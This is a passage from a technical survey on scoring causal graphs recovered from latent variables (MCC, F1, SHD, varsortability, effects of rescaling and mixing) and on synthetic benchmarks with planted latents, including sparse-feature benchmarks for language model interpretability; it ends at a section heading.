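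Papers that report MCC should also report the correlations between the true latents, or at least the largest ones, since an MCC of 0.99 means much less at $\rho = 0.9$ than at $\rho = 0$. When latents are correlated, Joshi and colleagues prefer $R^2$ as a second metric. It shows whether information is missing, but it can't reveal mixing, which MCC can also miss when latents are correlated. To detect mixing, it is better to add a regression of the recovered latents on the true ones when the mixing is linear, and T-MEX when it isn't and the number of latents is small. A good score for the recovered graph can't replace these checks, because Yao and colleagues found mixed latents whose graph had a structural Hamming distance of zero, meaning that every edge was correct.

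## Scoring a recovered causal graph

An experimenter who planted both the latents and the graph can check each recovered edge against the planted graph. They first have to match the recovered latents to the planted ones, put them in comparable units, and decide how small a coefficient counts as zero. Each of these choices can change the score even when the estimator's output stays the same.

### From matrices to a score

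The estimator returns lag matrices $\hat B_\tau$ and an instantaneous matrix $\hat M$, with rows and columns in the arbitrary order of the recovered latents. The matching used for MCC pairs each true latent $i$ with a recovered latent $\pi(i)$. The experimenter uses this matching to reorder the rows and columns of every matrix, then compares $\hat B_{\tau,\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ with $B_{\tau,ij}$.

In the legal example, suppose the encoder returns "affirmed" as latent 1 and "appeals" as latent 2. The estimated coefficient is then in row 1, column 2, and counts as one false edge and one missing edge until the reordering moves it to row 2, column 1. The matching should use only the latents' values. Choosing the order that makes the graphs agree would inflate the score, because any two graphs that each have a single edge between different latents agree under some order.

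If there are more recovered latents than true ones, this step discards the edges of the unmatched latents. For example, if the encoder split a true latent into three features, only one feature's edges are kept. Papers should therefore report how many latents went unmatched and whether their edges count as errors.

A threshold is needed to decide which coefficients count as edges, because training by gradient descent rarely leaves a coefficient at exactly zero, even with an L1 penalty. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, drop weights below 0.1 when they run DYNOTEARS, a method that estimates lagged and instantaneous matrices from observed time series. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, instead keep the $k$ strongest edges. Setting $k$ to the true number of edges makes precision and recall equal,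 but that number is unknown for a real network. Picking the threshold with the best score has the same problem. It is fairer to fix the threshold on separate simulations, or to plot precision against recall for all thresholds.

With $TP$ correct edges, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ missing ones, the usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12(FP+FN)}.$$

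Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the edge insertions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the recovered graph into the true one. SHD counts a reversed instantaneous edge as one error, while F1 counts it as a false positive (FP) and a false negative (FN). Lagged edges can run in both directions between two latents, so a reversed lagged edge is best counted as two errors, which makes SHD for lagged edges equal to $FP + FN$.

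Lohse and Wahl compute F1 separately for lagged and instantaneous edges. This is good practice because time fixes the direction of a lagged edge, while the estimator has to find the direction of an instantaneous one. Self-edges, which run from a latent to its own later values, are also worth scoring separately. If 1,024 latents each have one self-edge and there are 1,024 edges between different latents, an estimator that finds every self-edge and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, even though it has found none of the edges between different latents.

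*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) also reports structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the pairs of variables for which the recovered graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. SID depends mostly on the causal order and is less sensitive to the threshold than SHD.

### The score of an empty graph

With 1,024 latents and one lag, there are 1,048,576 possible edges. If 10% of them exist, a graph with no edges gets about 90% of the entries right. The table compares this graph with other uninformative graphs and with an estimator that finds 80% of the true edges and adds one false edge for every true edge it finds.

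| Recovered graph | Entries wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 10% density | 18% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Coin flip for each edge | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Complete | 90% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Finds 80%, half its edges false | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The useful estimator has the same SHD as the empty graph, about 105,000. The empty graph misses every true edge, so its SHD is $TP + FN$ in terms of the estimator's counts, while the estimator's own SHD is $FP + FN$. The estimator therefore has a lower SHD only if more than half of its edges are correct. F1 avoids this problem, but a complete graph, which is uninformative, still scores $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the density of the true graph.

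These floors help in interpreting published scores. Bae and colleagues report an F1 of 0.163 and a normalised SHD of 0.530 for a standard method of inferring brain connections from simulated EEG. If they normalised by the number of possible edges, that SHD is close to the coin flip's in the table. They also describe such methods as near chance.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) reports that the empty graph has an SHD of 17 on a real dataset of 11 proteins, whose accepted graph has 17 edges. Five methods averaged between 11.4 and 16.2 on resampled data, and the 16.2 came from a baseline that puts the proteins in random order. Even the best method made only about a third fewer errors than the empty graph.

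### Changing the units

Identifiability leaves the scale of each latent open. If the encoder returns $\hat z_i = d_i z_i$, substituting into the equation for $z_t$ gives

$$\hat B_{ij} = \frac{d_i}{d_j}\,B_{ij}$$

at every lag, and the same for $M$. A fixed threshold therefore depends on arbitrary units. Suppose the coefficient from "appeals" to "affirmed" is 0.6 and estimation error has left 0.02 in the opposite direction. If the encoder recovers "appeals" at ten times its true size, these become 0.06 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 then removes the true edge and keeps the false one.

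The remedy is to measure every latent in standard deviations. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion for time series, which multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of the cause and divides it by that of the effect. The factors $d_i$ and $d_j$ then cancel.

When latents are sparse, standardised coefficients can understate the influence of rare causes. For example, suppose a cause has value 1 on 0.01% of tokens, its effect has value 1 on 1%, and both are otherwise 0. Their standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.1, so standardising turns a coefficient of 0.6 into 0.06. The threshold may then drop this edge even though the effect is large whenever the cause occurs.

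Standardising after training is also too late to correct the edge penalty's effect on training. The L1 penalty in Song and colleagues' estimator applies to the raw coefficients, so the change of units above reduces the penalty on the true edge from 0.6 to 0.06 and increases the penalty on the false one. Which edges remain after training can therefore depend on the scales the encoder happens to learn.

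### Mixing the latents

Mixing does more damage than rescaling because it creates edges. Let the encoder return $\hat z_t = C z_t$ for an invertible matrix $C$. With one lag and no instantaneous effects, replacing $z_t$ by $C^{-1}\hat z_t$ gives

$$\hat z_t = C B C^{-1}\, \hat z_{t-1} + C\epsilon_t.$$

Take two independent latents of unit variance that influence only their own later values, and an encoder that mixes a fifth of each into the other:

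$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C B C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8125 & -0.0625 \\ 0.0625 & 0.4875 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation of each recovered latent with its true one is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, so MCC is 0.98, but the recovered graph has two false edges of size 0.0625. A threshold of 0.1 removes them and makes the graph perfect, while at 0.05 half its edges are false. With self-effects of 0.9 and 0, the same encoder has the same MCC but produces false edges of size 0.19, which exceed both thresholds. In general, the size of the false edges is $0.2/0.96$ times the difference between the two self-effects.

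Mixing affects the instantaneous graph more. The noise terms in this example have variances 0.36 and 0.75, and mixing gives them a correlation of 0.41. An estimator that requires independent noise must account for this correlation, most obviously by adding an edge to $\hat M$. Fitting an edge from latent 2 to latent 1 by least squares gives a false coefficient of 0.29 and changes the lagged coefficient between them from −0.06 to −0.20. Most thresholds would keep this false instantaneous edge, even though the error in the variables is small.

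In a large graph, contaminating one recovered latent with another adds many false edges. If recovered latent $i$ contains a small share $e$ of latent $k$, then $k$'s causes also appear as causes of $i$, with coefficients $e$ times the originals. Similarly, $i$'s effects also appear as effects of $k$, with coefficients $-e$ times the originals. At 1,024 latents and 10% density, each latent has about 102 causes and 102 effects, so this contamination adds about 180 false entries. All of them are small, which is one reason to report results at several thresholds.

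Bae and colleagues prove that the expected error in the edge scores is at most the error the estimator would make with the true latents, plus a constant times the root-mean-square error of the recovered latents. The constant measures how steeply the scores change with the latents. This bound applies to continuous edge scores but not to thresholded ones, since a tiny change can push a coefficient across the threshold. It still suggests a useful experiment, which is to run the graph estimator on the true latents as well. If the graph is poor even then, better variables won't be enough to fix it.

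### A correct graph of the wrong variables

A recovered graph can score perfectly even when a recovered latent mixes several true ones. Yao and colleagues show this in a simulation with three true latents, where latent 1 causes latent 2 and both cause latent 3. The first recovered latent is a mixture of latents 1 and 2, while the other two are exact multiples of latents 2 and 3. The researchers drew 100 sets of coefficients and ran LiNGAM, a standard method for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, on the recovered latents. SHD was zero, a perfect score, for 77 of the sets.

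A score of zero is easy to get in this setting. The true graph has an edge between every pair of latents, so a method that finds all three edges only has to get the order right, and a random order has a one in six chance of being right. The noise in latents 2 and 3 is also tiny, with coefficients between 0.005 and 0.02, compared with causal coefficients between 1 and 10. Latent 2 is therefore almost a multiple of latent 1, and so is any mixture of the two with positive weights. If the noise terms have equal variance, the mixture's correlation with latent 1 is above 0.999. MCC would also fail to detect the mixing, so the demonstration needs T-MEX or a regression on the true latents.

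SHD can also fail to detect mixing without such extreme coefficients. Let two independent latents have equal variance and the same self-effect of 0.8, so that $B$ is 0.8 times the identity matrix. Then $C B C^{-1} = B$ for every $C$, so even the sum-and-difference encoder recovers the lagged graph and its coefficients exactly. The noise terms also stay uncorrelated, so least squares finds no false instantaneous edge.

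A graph score needs to be reported with a variable score that detects whether a recovered latent mixes several true ones. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, recover latents of physical systems from a video model and report both kinds of score. They prove that the lagged graph carries over when each recovered latent is an invertible function of a single true one. But their near-perfect results are for blockwise $R^2$, which ignores mixing within a group of latents, so those results do not show that this condition holds.

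### Pooling the lags

Many papers reduce the lag matrices to one summary graph, with an edge from $j$ to $i$ if there is one at any lag. Song and colleagues do something similar on language models, keeping the largest coefficient over 20 lags. The summary graph is easier to read, but it hides timing errors. If the true edge has a lag of 12 and the estimator finds it at 3, the full graph has two errors (a missing edge at lag 12 and a false one at lag 3), while the summary graph has none.

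The summary graph also loses information about how an effect changes over time. A latent might raise another by 0.5 one token later and lower it by 0.5 two tokens later, but the summary graph shows only one edge, with whichever sign the tie-break selects. Herman and colleagues point out that the summary graph can also contain cycles, when $i$ influences $j$ at one lag and $j$ influences $i$ at another. Such a system is valid because every influence still runs forward in time, but its summary graph no longer gives a causal order.

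Pooling lags into a summary graph also raises the F1 that a complete graph gets. If 10% of possible edges exist at each of 20 lags, independently, 88% of pairs have an edge in the summary graph, and a complete graph scores 0.94. Pooling also accumulates false edges. If noise exceeds the threshold in 1% of entries at each lag, again independently, 18% of unconnected pairs get a false edge. The maximum over 20 lags therefore needs a higher threshold than a single lag does.

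### Simulated graphs that reveal their order

A method can also score well because the variances in the simulated data reveal the causal direction. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$ through $Y = wX + N$, and a method chooses the direction with the smaller total squared error. With correlation $r$, the model $X \to Y$ has error $\text{Var}(X) + (1-r^2)\text{Var}(Y)$, and the reverse model swaps the two variances. The first error minus the second is $r^2(\text{Var}(X) - \text{Var}(Y))$, so the method always draws the arrow towards the variable with the larger variance. This is correct in most simulations, because an effect's variance includes variance from its causes plus its own noise.

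Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald call the pattern varsortability. They measure it as the share of directed paths from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, counting paths of different lengths between the same pair separately. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the causal order, and a value of 0.5 means that variance is uninformative. In a common setup, with coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, average varsortability was above 0.94.

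The baseline sortnregress orders the variables by variance alone, then regresses each on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak edges. On 50-variable graphs it matched NOTEARS, a well-known method that searches for an acyclic graph by gradient descent. After the data were standardised, NOTEARS did far worse and sortnregress did no better than it would with the variables in random order.

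According to Lohse and Wahl, Ng and colleagues replied in 2024 that NOTEARS can fail even when varsortability is high. They also argued that its poor results on standardised data were to be expected, since the method assumes equal noise variances and standardising breaks that assumption. This is a fair explanation of why the scores drop, but it does not make the earlier scores more impressive, because sorting by variance achieved them too.

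Standardising doesn't remove every clue to the causal order, either. In a chain of three variables with coefficients of 1 and unit noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. After standardising, the correlation between neighbours still rises in the causal direction, from 0.71 for the first link to 0.82 for the second. Reisach and colleagues generalised this in 2023 using $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain. It also tends to increase along the causal order, and changing units doesn't affect it. On standardised data where this pattern was strong, a baseline that sorts variables by $R^2$ did as well as or better than established methods.

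In simulated time series, the variables' variances reveal causal direction mostly for instantaneous edges. Lohse and Wahl simulated 500 random systems at each of four sizes and found a varsortability of about 0.71 for instantaneous edges and 0.54 to 0.56 for lagged ones. DYNOTEARS's F1 score on instantaneous edges rose with varsortability, while its score on lagged edges hardly changed. Above a varsortability of 0.6, the time-series version of sortnregress seemed to outperform DYNOTEARS.

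The variances of recovered latents depend on the encoder's scale, so they may not reveal the causal order. They can again reveal it if the simulation and the decoder both use direction vectors of unit length, which fixes the scale. The $R^2$ pattern does not depend on scale, so it can still reveal the order. In the synthetic runs of Song and colleagues, the lower-triangular form of $\hat M$ directly reveals the edge directions if the simulated latents follow the same order.

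Researchers disagree about how much varsortability real data contain. Herman and colleagues consider it an artefact, since people choose the units. Lohse and Wahl found values of 0.07 to 0.43 for river networks and mostly above 0.9 for a laboratory apparatus with known causes, and conclude that scales may carry causal information. The scale of a latent is a convention of the encoder, so for latents Herman and colleagues' view seems safer.

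Designing a neutral simulation has proved difficult. Herman and colleagues review several rescaling schemes and find that most reverse the old pattern. For example, giving each variable equal amounts of noise and explained variance removes varsortability but makes $R^2$ fall along the causal order about as strongly as it rose before. They propose drawing standardised coefficients directly and extend the method to time series. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) follows their design, reports both kinds of sortability for its synthetic data and tests its method at several levels of the $R^2$ pattern.

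For any simulation, running regressions with the latents sorted by variance, by $R^2$ and at random gives three simple baselines for checking how much variance and $R^2$ reveal about the causal order. Each baseline regresses every latent on those before it, using the same recovered latents and threshold as the method under test. If sorting by variance or $R^2$ does as well as the method, the graph score is no evidence that the method can find causal directions when neither variance nor $R^2$ reveals them.

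## Synthetic time series with planted causal latents

Before applying their estimator to a language model, Song and colleagues tested it in two experiments on artificial activations generated from latents they had planted. In one, they used three latents and compared the recovered matrices with the true ones. In the other, they used up to 1,024 latents, close to the width of a small language model, but the only accuracy score they reported was MCC.

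### Three latents over two tokens

The planted matrices in the small experiment are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each sequence has two tokens. Every latent influences its own value at the next token, and latent 2 also influences latent 1 at the next token. Within a token, latent 1 influences latent 2, which influences latent 3. At the first token, the latents are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. At the second, each latent is the sum of any lagged effects, any same-token effects and Laplace noise with scale 1. A random 3 × 3 matrix $A$ then turns the latents into activations.

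The estimator trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, about 51 million sequences in total. Song and colleagues plot the true and estimated matrices side by side and describe both graphs as precisely recovered. A third plot shows a close match between each true latent and one recovered latent. They don't report an F1 score, an SHD or an average coefficient error.

This is a fair first check of the code, but the data are easier than the model they are meant to represent. At the first token, the three latents are independent and uniform, so linear independent component analysis, a decades-old method for finding statistically independent directions, can recover $A$ from that token alone. Regressions can then recover both matrices, given the order of the latents within a token. Song and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the experiment can't show whether modelling time helped.

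These data have little temporal structure. The uniform starting values have variance 1/12 and the noise has variance 2, so the first token explains only 2% to 5% of the variance of each latent at the second. By contrast, Lubana and colleagues found that context explains much of the variance in language model activations. The planted system also could not run for the length of a text, because $B$ and $M$ together amplify one combination of the latents by about 18% per token, or roughly 17 million times over 100 tokens.

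The theorem doesn't cover the experiment either. Its conditions involve three consecutive tokens given the one before them, so it applies only to sequences of at least four tokens.

### From 64 to 1,024 latents

The larger experiment keeps the two-token sequences and the Laplace noise. A random 10% of the entries of $B$ are nonzero. $M$ is a chain in which each latent influences the next with coefficient 0.5. The appendix gives a range of 64 to 1,024 latents, while the main text starts at 128. Each run uses 50 million samples, to match the number of tokens in the language model runs. MCC stayed at about 0.9 throughout.

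Song and colleagues report no graph score for these runs. At 1,024 latents, the planted graph has about 105,000 lagged edges and 1,023 instantaneous ones, and they don't report how many of these the estimator found.

If the true latents were known, the 50 million samples would be enough to estimate each lagged coefficient with a standard error of about 0.0007. Errors in the lagged graph would therefore come almost entirely from errors in the recovered latents. At an MCC of 0.9, the latents could easily be wrong enough to produce false edges, which can occur even at an MCC of 0.98.

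### A wrong solution that also scores about 0.9

The training loss has a more specific problem with the instantaneous graph. Suppose that the encoder returns $u_t = (I - M)z_t$ instead of $z_t$. In the chain, this subtracts half of each latent's predecessor from it. Now let the estimated instantaneous matrix be zero and the estimated lagged matrix be $B(I-M)^{-1}$. The residual is

$$u_t - B(I-M)^{-1}u_{t-1} = (I-M)z_t - Bz_{t-1} = \epsilon_t,$$

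which is exactly the true noise. The decoder can undo the subtraction, so reconstruction is also perfect. The reconstruction and noise terms are therefore identical for the planted solution and for this one, which has no instantaneous edges at all.

Only the edge penalty can separate the planted matrices from the alternative, and in the small experiment it favours the alternative. Song and colleagues set its weight to $10^{-3}$ for $M$ and $10^{-8}$ for $B$. The penalty is therefore about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for the planted matrices, nearly all of it from $M$, and about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the alternative. Counting edges, as the theorem does, would correctly select the planted graph, which has six edges against the alternative's seven. The plots show that training recovered $M$, so something other than these three terms must have led it to the planted solution, possibly weight decay or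 the starting weights.

In the larger experiment, an estimator that missed every instantaneous edge would be hard to notice. It would recover $z_i - 0.5\,z_{i-1}$ in place of each latent $z_i$. At the first token, where the latents are independent, the correlation between the two is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$. At the second token, it is about $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$ for all but the first few latents in the chain. These values hardly depend on the number of latents, so the estimator's MCC would be roughly 0.9 at every size, matching the results Song and colleagues report.

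The lagged graph would also contain errors. For each true lagged edge from latent $k$, multiplying $B$ by $(I-M)^{-1}$ adds a false edge from latent $k-1$ at half the size, another from $k-2$ at a quarter, and so on. This doesn't prove that the large runs reached this solution. A plot of $\hat M$ at 1,024 latents, or an F1 for each graph, would show whether they did.

### What the estimator was given

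The synthetic data in these experiments match the estimator's assumptions. They follow its equations exactly, with linear mixing, linear influences and a single lag. The mixing matrix is square and invertible, with as many latents as activation dimensions. The noise is Laplace, the distribution that the L1 noise penalty assumes. Any of these assumptions could be wrong for a language model, and the experiments don't vary them.

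The lower-triangular constraint on $\hat M$ also supplies the correct direction of every instantaneous edge if the encoder outputs the latents in their planted order. However, the encoder may number its outputs in any order, and a chain has only one order in which every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one. With three latents, that is one order in six. With 1,024 latents in a random order, the constraint would set the entries for about half of the chain's edges to zero. The encoder could then use the solution without instantaneous edges without fitting the data any worse. The constraint may therefore help with three latents and hurt with 1,024.

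The language model runs differ from the synthetic ones in almost every respect:

| | Synthetic runs | Language model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimensions | 3, then 64 to 1,024 | 768 |
| Latents | same as dimensions | 768, 3,072 or 6,144 |
| Lags | 1 | up to 5 or 20 |
| Activity per token | every latent | 25 or 100 latents when TopK is on |
| Noise | Laplace | unknown |
| Accuracy of the graph | plots for three latents | cannot be measured |

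The number of latents is the most important difference. With a linear encoder and 768 dimensions, at most 768 of the 3,072 latents can vary independently. The model requires all their noise terms to be independent, and they can't be unless the TopK filter changes this. The argument for recovery then depends on sparsity, which the synthetic runs don't test because their latents are never zero.

The synthetic results support the one language model setting with matching dimensions, which has 768 latents. Training was less stable in that setting than with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, and Song and colleagues chose the two larger sizes for their case studies.

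### Why the nonlinear methods stop earlier

Song and colleagues compare how their estimator and two earlier methods scale. IDOL, the nonlinear method that Li, Shen and colleagues proposed along with the theorem, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. iCITRIS, which learns from interventions on the latents, did not scale beyond 16.

The bottleneck in IDOL is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every estimated noise term with respect to every latent. IDOL uses it to compute the probability of the latents and identify which influences are present. In a nonlinear model, the derivatives change with the input, so IDOL has to compute a new table for every sample. For 1,024 latents, one lag and a batch of 1,024 samples, the tables contain about 2.1 billion numbers, or 8.6 gigabytes in single precision. With 3,072 latents, they take up 77 gigabytes. Training also requires differentiating through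 these tables, which means storing intermediate results.

Computing Jacobians is also slow. Song and colleagues estimate that one Jacobian takes about ten seconds at several thousand dimensions. At that rate, a million evaluations would take 116 days, and they estimate that training needs millions. In the linear model, the derivatives are the same everywhere and are given directly by the parameters, as $I - \hat M$ for latents at the same token and $-\hat B$ for those at the previous one.

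Song and colleagues attribute the scaling problems of both methods to Jacobians, but they measured time and memory only for IDOL. They also give no MCC for either method at a size where both could run, so the comparison shows only that the linear estimator uses less time and memory, not that it is more accurate.

### Simulated videos with known states

To test a method outside its assumptions, researchers need data with known latents and a structure that the method's designers didn't choose. CausalVerse, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, provides such data as images and videos. Its 24 scenes include four of people in rooms, ten of physical processes such as falls and collisions, five of robots and five of traffic. Each scene has 3 to 129 latent variables. The simulator records all of them, along with the causal graph, and researchers can change the simulation to satisfy or break a particular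 assumption.

Many of the scenes violate the methods' assumptions. An object's mass stays constant throughout a video, so it has no new noise at each frame. Physical laws determine some variables from others, which conflicts with the requirement that every combination of values be possible. Chen and colleagues also deliberately ran methods whose assumptions were not met, and wrong scene labels produced the $R^2$ of −6.77 mentioned earlier.

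Sandilya and colleagues tested temporal methods on two CausalVerse systems, a falling body and a robot, and on Microduck, a simulated two-legged robot that receives movement commands. They trained a diffusion model, a type of generator, on the videos, froze it, and then trained a small map from its internal representation of each frame to a few recovered variables. Two versions of this map, TCL and GCL, learn by contrasting frames from different times or conditions. The comparison methods include IDOL, its predecessor TDRL, and iVAE, which uses side information such as time or control inputs. The falling body and Microduck each had 5,000 videos and the CausalVerse robot had 2,700, with a fifth held out for testing. All scores are averages over five seeds.

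| System | Method | MCC | $R^2$ | F1 of lagged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | IDOL | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| | TDRL | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | iVAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| | TCL | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot | IDOL | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | TDRL | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| | iVAE | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | TCL | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Microduck | IDOL | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| | TDRL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
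| | iVAE | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| | TCL | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

IDOL is the method in this table most similar to Song and colleagues' estimator, and its MCC is between 0.31 and 0.41. According to its theorem, each latent is recovered separately when the assumptions hold. These systems have few enough variables that the Jacobian is feasible to compute, so scale can't explain the low MCC. Either the assumptions fail here or training doesn't reach the solution the theorem describes, but the table doesn't show which. TCL and iVAE do recover nearly all the information, but their MCC stays below 0.72, so the individual variables remain mixed or distorted.

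The graph scores look far better than the variable scores. On the robot, for example, IDOL has a graph F1 of 0.88 but an MCC of 0.41. This is probably because Sandilya and colleagues align the recovered variables with the simulator's known states and then estimate the graph from the aligned versions. They also give each method the true number of causes for every variable, so it only has to choose which ones. Both steps need information that nobody has for a language model.

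A random graph with the right number of edges would have an F1 roughly equal to the density of the true graph. The published accuracies imply densities of about 25%, 5% and 24% for the three systems, so all the methods easily beat that baseline. The main results do not include a harder baseline that passes random features of the video through the same alignment. The paper's SHD values also need care, because they appear to count errors per true edge for the falling body, while for Microduck they count errors per possible edge, which makes the values look smaller.

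Microduck allows a further test because researchers can rerun the simulator with a different command. Sandilya and colleagues started 100 pairs of runs from the same state, changed one movement command in each pair, and compared the next 25 steps with predictions from the TCL representation. The predictions had the right direction and roughly the right course over time, but they underestimated the immediate response. This is useful evidence about the learned dynamics. The representation's MCC is only 0.63, so a representation can predict the effects of commands well without recovering every variable separately.

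All of these systems are simulations. Chen and colleagues list a physical system among related benchmarks, the Light Tunnel, which is an optical apparatus whose controls supply the true values. The advantage of a real apparatus is that no programmer chose its imperfections. However, the Light Tunnel has about 60,000 images and only three to five latent variables, so a test on it provides little evidence about recovering thousands of latents.

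### Noise that depends on the latents

Methods can also fail because they assume the wrong kind of noise. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise that depends on the latents. In its example, the latent is a patient's lung cancer and the observation is a chest X-ray. The disease affects how deeply the patient breathes in, which changes many parts of the image at once, so different regions remain correlated even when the state of the disease is known. Earlier identifiability results don't cover this case because they require that the observation can be split into three parts that are independent once the latents are known.

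The paper measures the size of the violation and proves that if the violation is small enough, the latents can still be separated from the noise exactly. Separating the latents from each other then takes extra assumptions about sparsity and independence. For larger violations, the paper proves an upper bound on the error, which grows with the violation. This bound applies only to recovering the latents as a group, not to separating them from each other.

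The paper tests each result on its own synthetic dataset, using MCC to score the first and $R^2$ to score the second. The new method, which models the dependence between noise and latents, scored highest on both. On the first dataset, a method that assumes the three parts are independent scored much lower, and removing the dependence from the new method lowered its MCC. The paper plots these scores and discusses only their order.

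These experiments test a method that uses prior knowledge of which assumption is violated. A researcher studying a language model's real activations doesn't have that knowledge, so the method that wrongly assumes independence is the more relevant comparison. The model in these experiments also has no time dimension, so the results can't show how such noise would affect a lagged graph.

### Latents above the latents

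Language probably has latents at several levels. A broad latent, such as "this is an appellate opinion", persists for thousands of tokens and influences narrower ones, such as "affirmed". *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods that assume a single level fail here. Only the lowest level affects the observation directly, and each level adds its own noise to what it receives from above, so the observation at one time step doesn't determine the higher latents. The paper proves that with $L$ levels, $2L+1$ neighbouring observations are enough to recover all the latents as a group, under conditions on how much the levels influence the data. With two levels, five tokens are enough, whereas the linear encoder of Song and colleagues reads only one token at a time.

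Omitting a broad latent can add false edges to the recovered graph, even when the other latents are recovered perfectly. Suppose a broad latent $u$ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. Two narrow latents each equal $u$ plus their own independent noise of variance 1, and neither influences the other. An estimator recovers both narrow latents perfectly, so their MCC is 1, but omits $u$. Regressing each narrow latent on the previous values of both gives four coefficients, all equal to 0.3. The recovered graph therefore has two false edges between the narrow latents, one in each direction.

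Neither more data nor a different random seed would remove these edges, because they accurately describe how one latent helps predict the other. For a language model, this seems a more likely source of error than the wrong noise distribution, because topics, genres and speakers each affect many narrower features at once.

### What success and failure imply for a real network

Success on planted latents shows that an estimator can work under the simulated conditions, and rules out some coding errors and hopeless optimisation problems. The synthetic runs of Song and colleagues support this for three latents, and for the approximate recovery of up to 1,024 latents when dimensions match. They don't provide evidence about the graph at that size, or about either the latents or the graph when 3,072 features share 768 dimensions. The 0.9 from the synthetic runs therefore can't be applied to a language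 model graph with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions.

If a method fails on synthetic data that satisfy all its assumptions, there is little reason to trust its output on a real network, where the truth is at least as complicated and the assumptions are less likely to hold. A failure caused by a broken assumption matters only if the network breaks the same assumption. There is good reason to expect that a real network has broad latents that the set omits and statistics that change along the text. It is harder to judge whether its noise depends on the latents.

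Researchers could make the synthetic data more like their own case by planting latents that resemble the ones they recovered. They would take the decoder, $\hat B$ and $\hat M$ from a finished language model run and use them to generate artificial activations with the same number of latents, the same lags and the same sparsity. They would then retrain the estimator from new starting weights and compare its output with the matrices that generated the data. If the estimator can't recover its own graph from data which that graph generated, the original graph should not be interpreted causally. Success would show that the estimator can find such a graph, but showing that the network's activations follow one would still require evidence from the network.

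## Synthetic activations with planted sparse features

Song and colleagues generate time series from a known causal process, but their latents are always active and never outnumber the dimensions. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders instead build synthetic data from thousands of features that are rarely active, differ widely in frequency and depend on one another in hierarchies, as the features of a language model seem to. These features outnumber the dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, which is known as superposition.

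The artificial activations in these benchmarks are independent draws with no time order, so the benchmarks can test whether a method finds the right variables but not whether it recovers a lagged graph. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a benchmark that plants both a lagged graph and sparse features in superposition.

### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most developed of these benchmarks. Its standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and each feature is a fixed direction of unit length. To produce one activation, the program draws mildly correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. The thresholds determine how often each feature is active, from 40% of samples for the most common to 0.05% for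 the rarest. About 34 features are active at a time. Each active feature gets a random strength, and the activation is the sum of the active directions, weighted by these strengths, plus a constant vector.

Two thirds of the features (10,880) form 128 trees. Each root has four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. At most one child of a parent can be active at a time.

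With 21 times as many features as dimensions, the average feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2,304 dimensions, would have similar overlap if it stored a billion features.

Adding a lagged graph to this generator looks feasible. For example, an active "appeals" feature could raise the probability that "affirmed" is active twelve samples later, with a lower base rate for "affirmed" to keep its overall frequency the same. The experimenter would then know both the features and the edges.

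The benchmark has two main scores. GT-MCC compares the learned and true feature directions, and the firing F1 measures how well each learned latent detects the true feature its direction most resembles.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real SAEs also to have fewer latents than the model has true features. GT-MCC ignores the 12,288 features that are not matched to a latent. Counting them as zero would cap the score at 0.25. A dictionary of random directions would score roughly 0.15, since a random direction overlaps with its nearest true feature about as much as the true features overlap with each other.

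### Which SAEs recover the features

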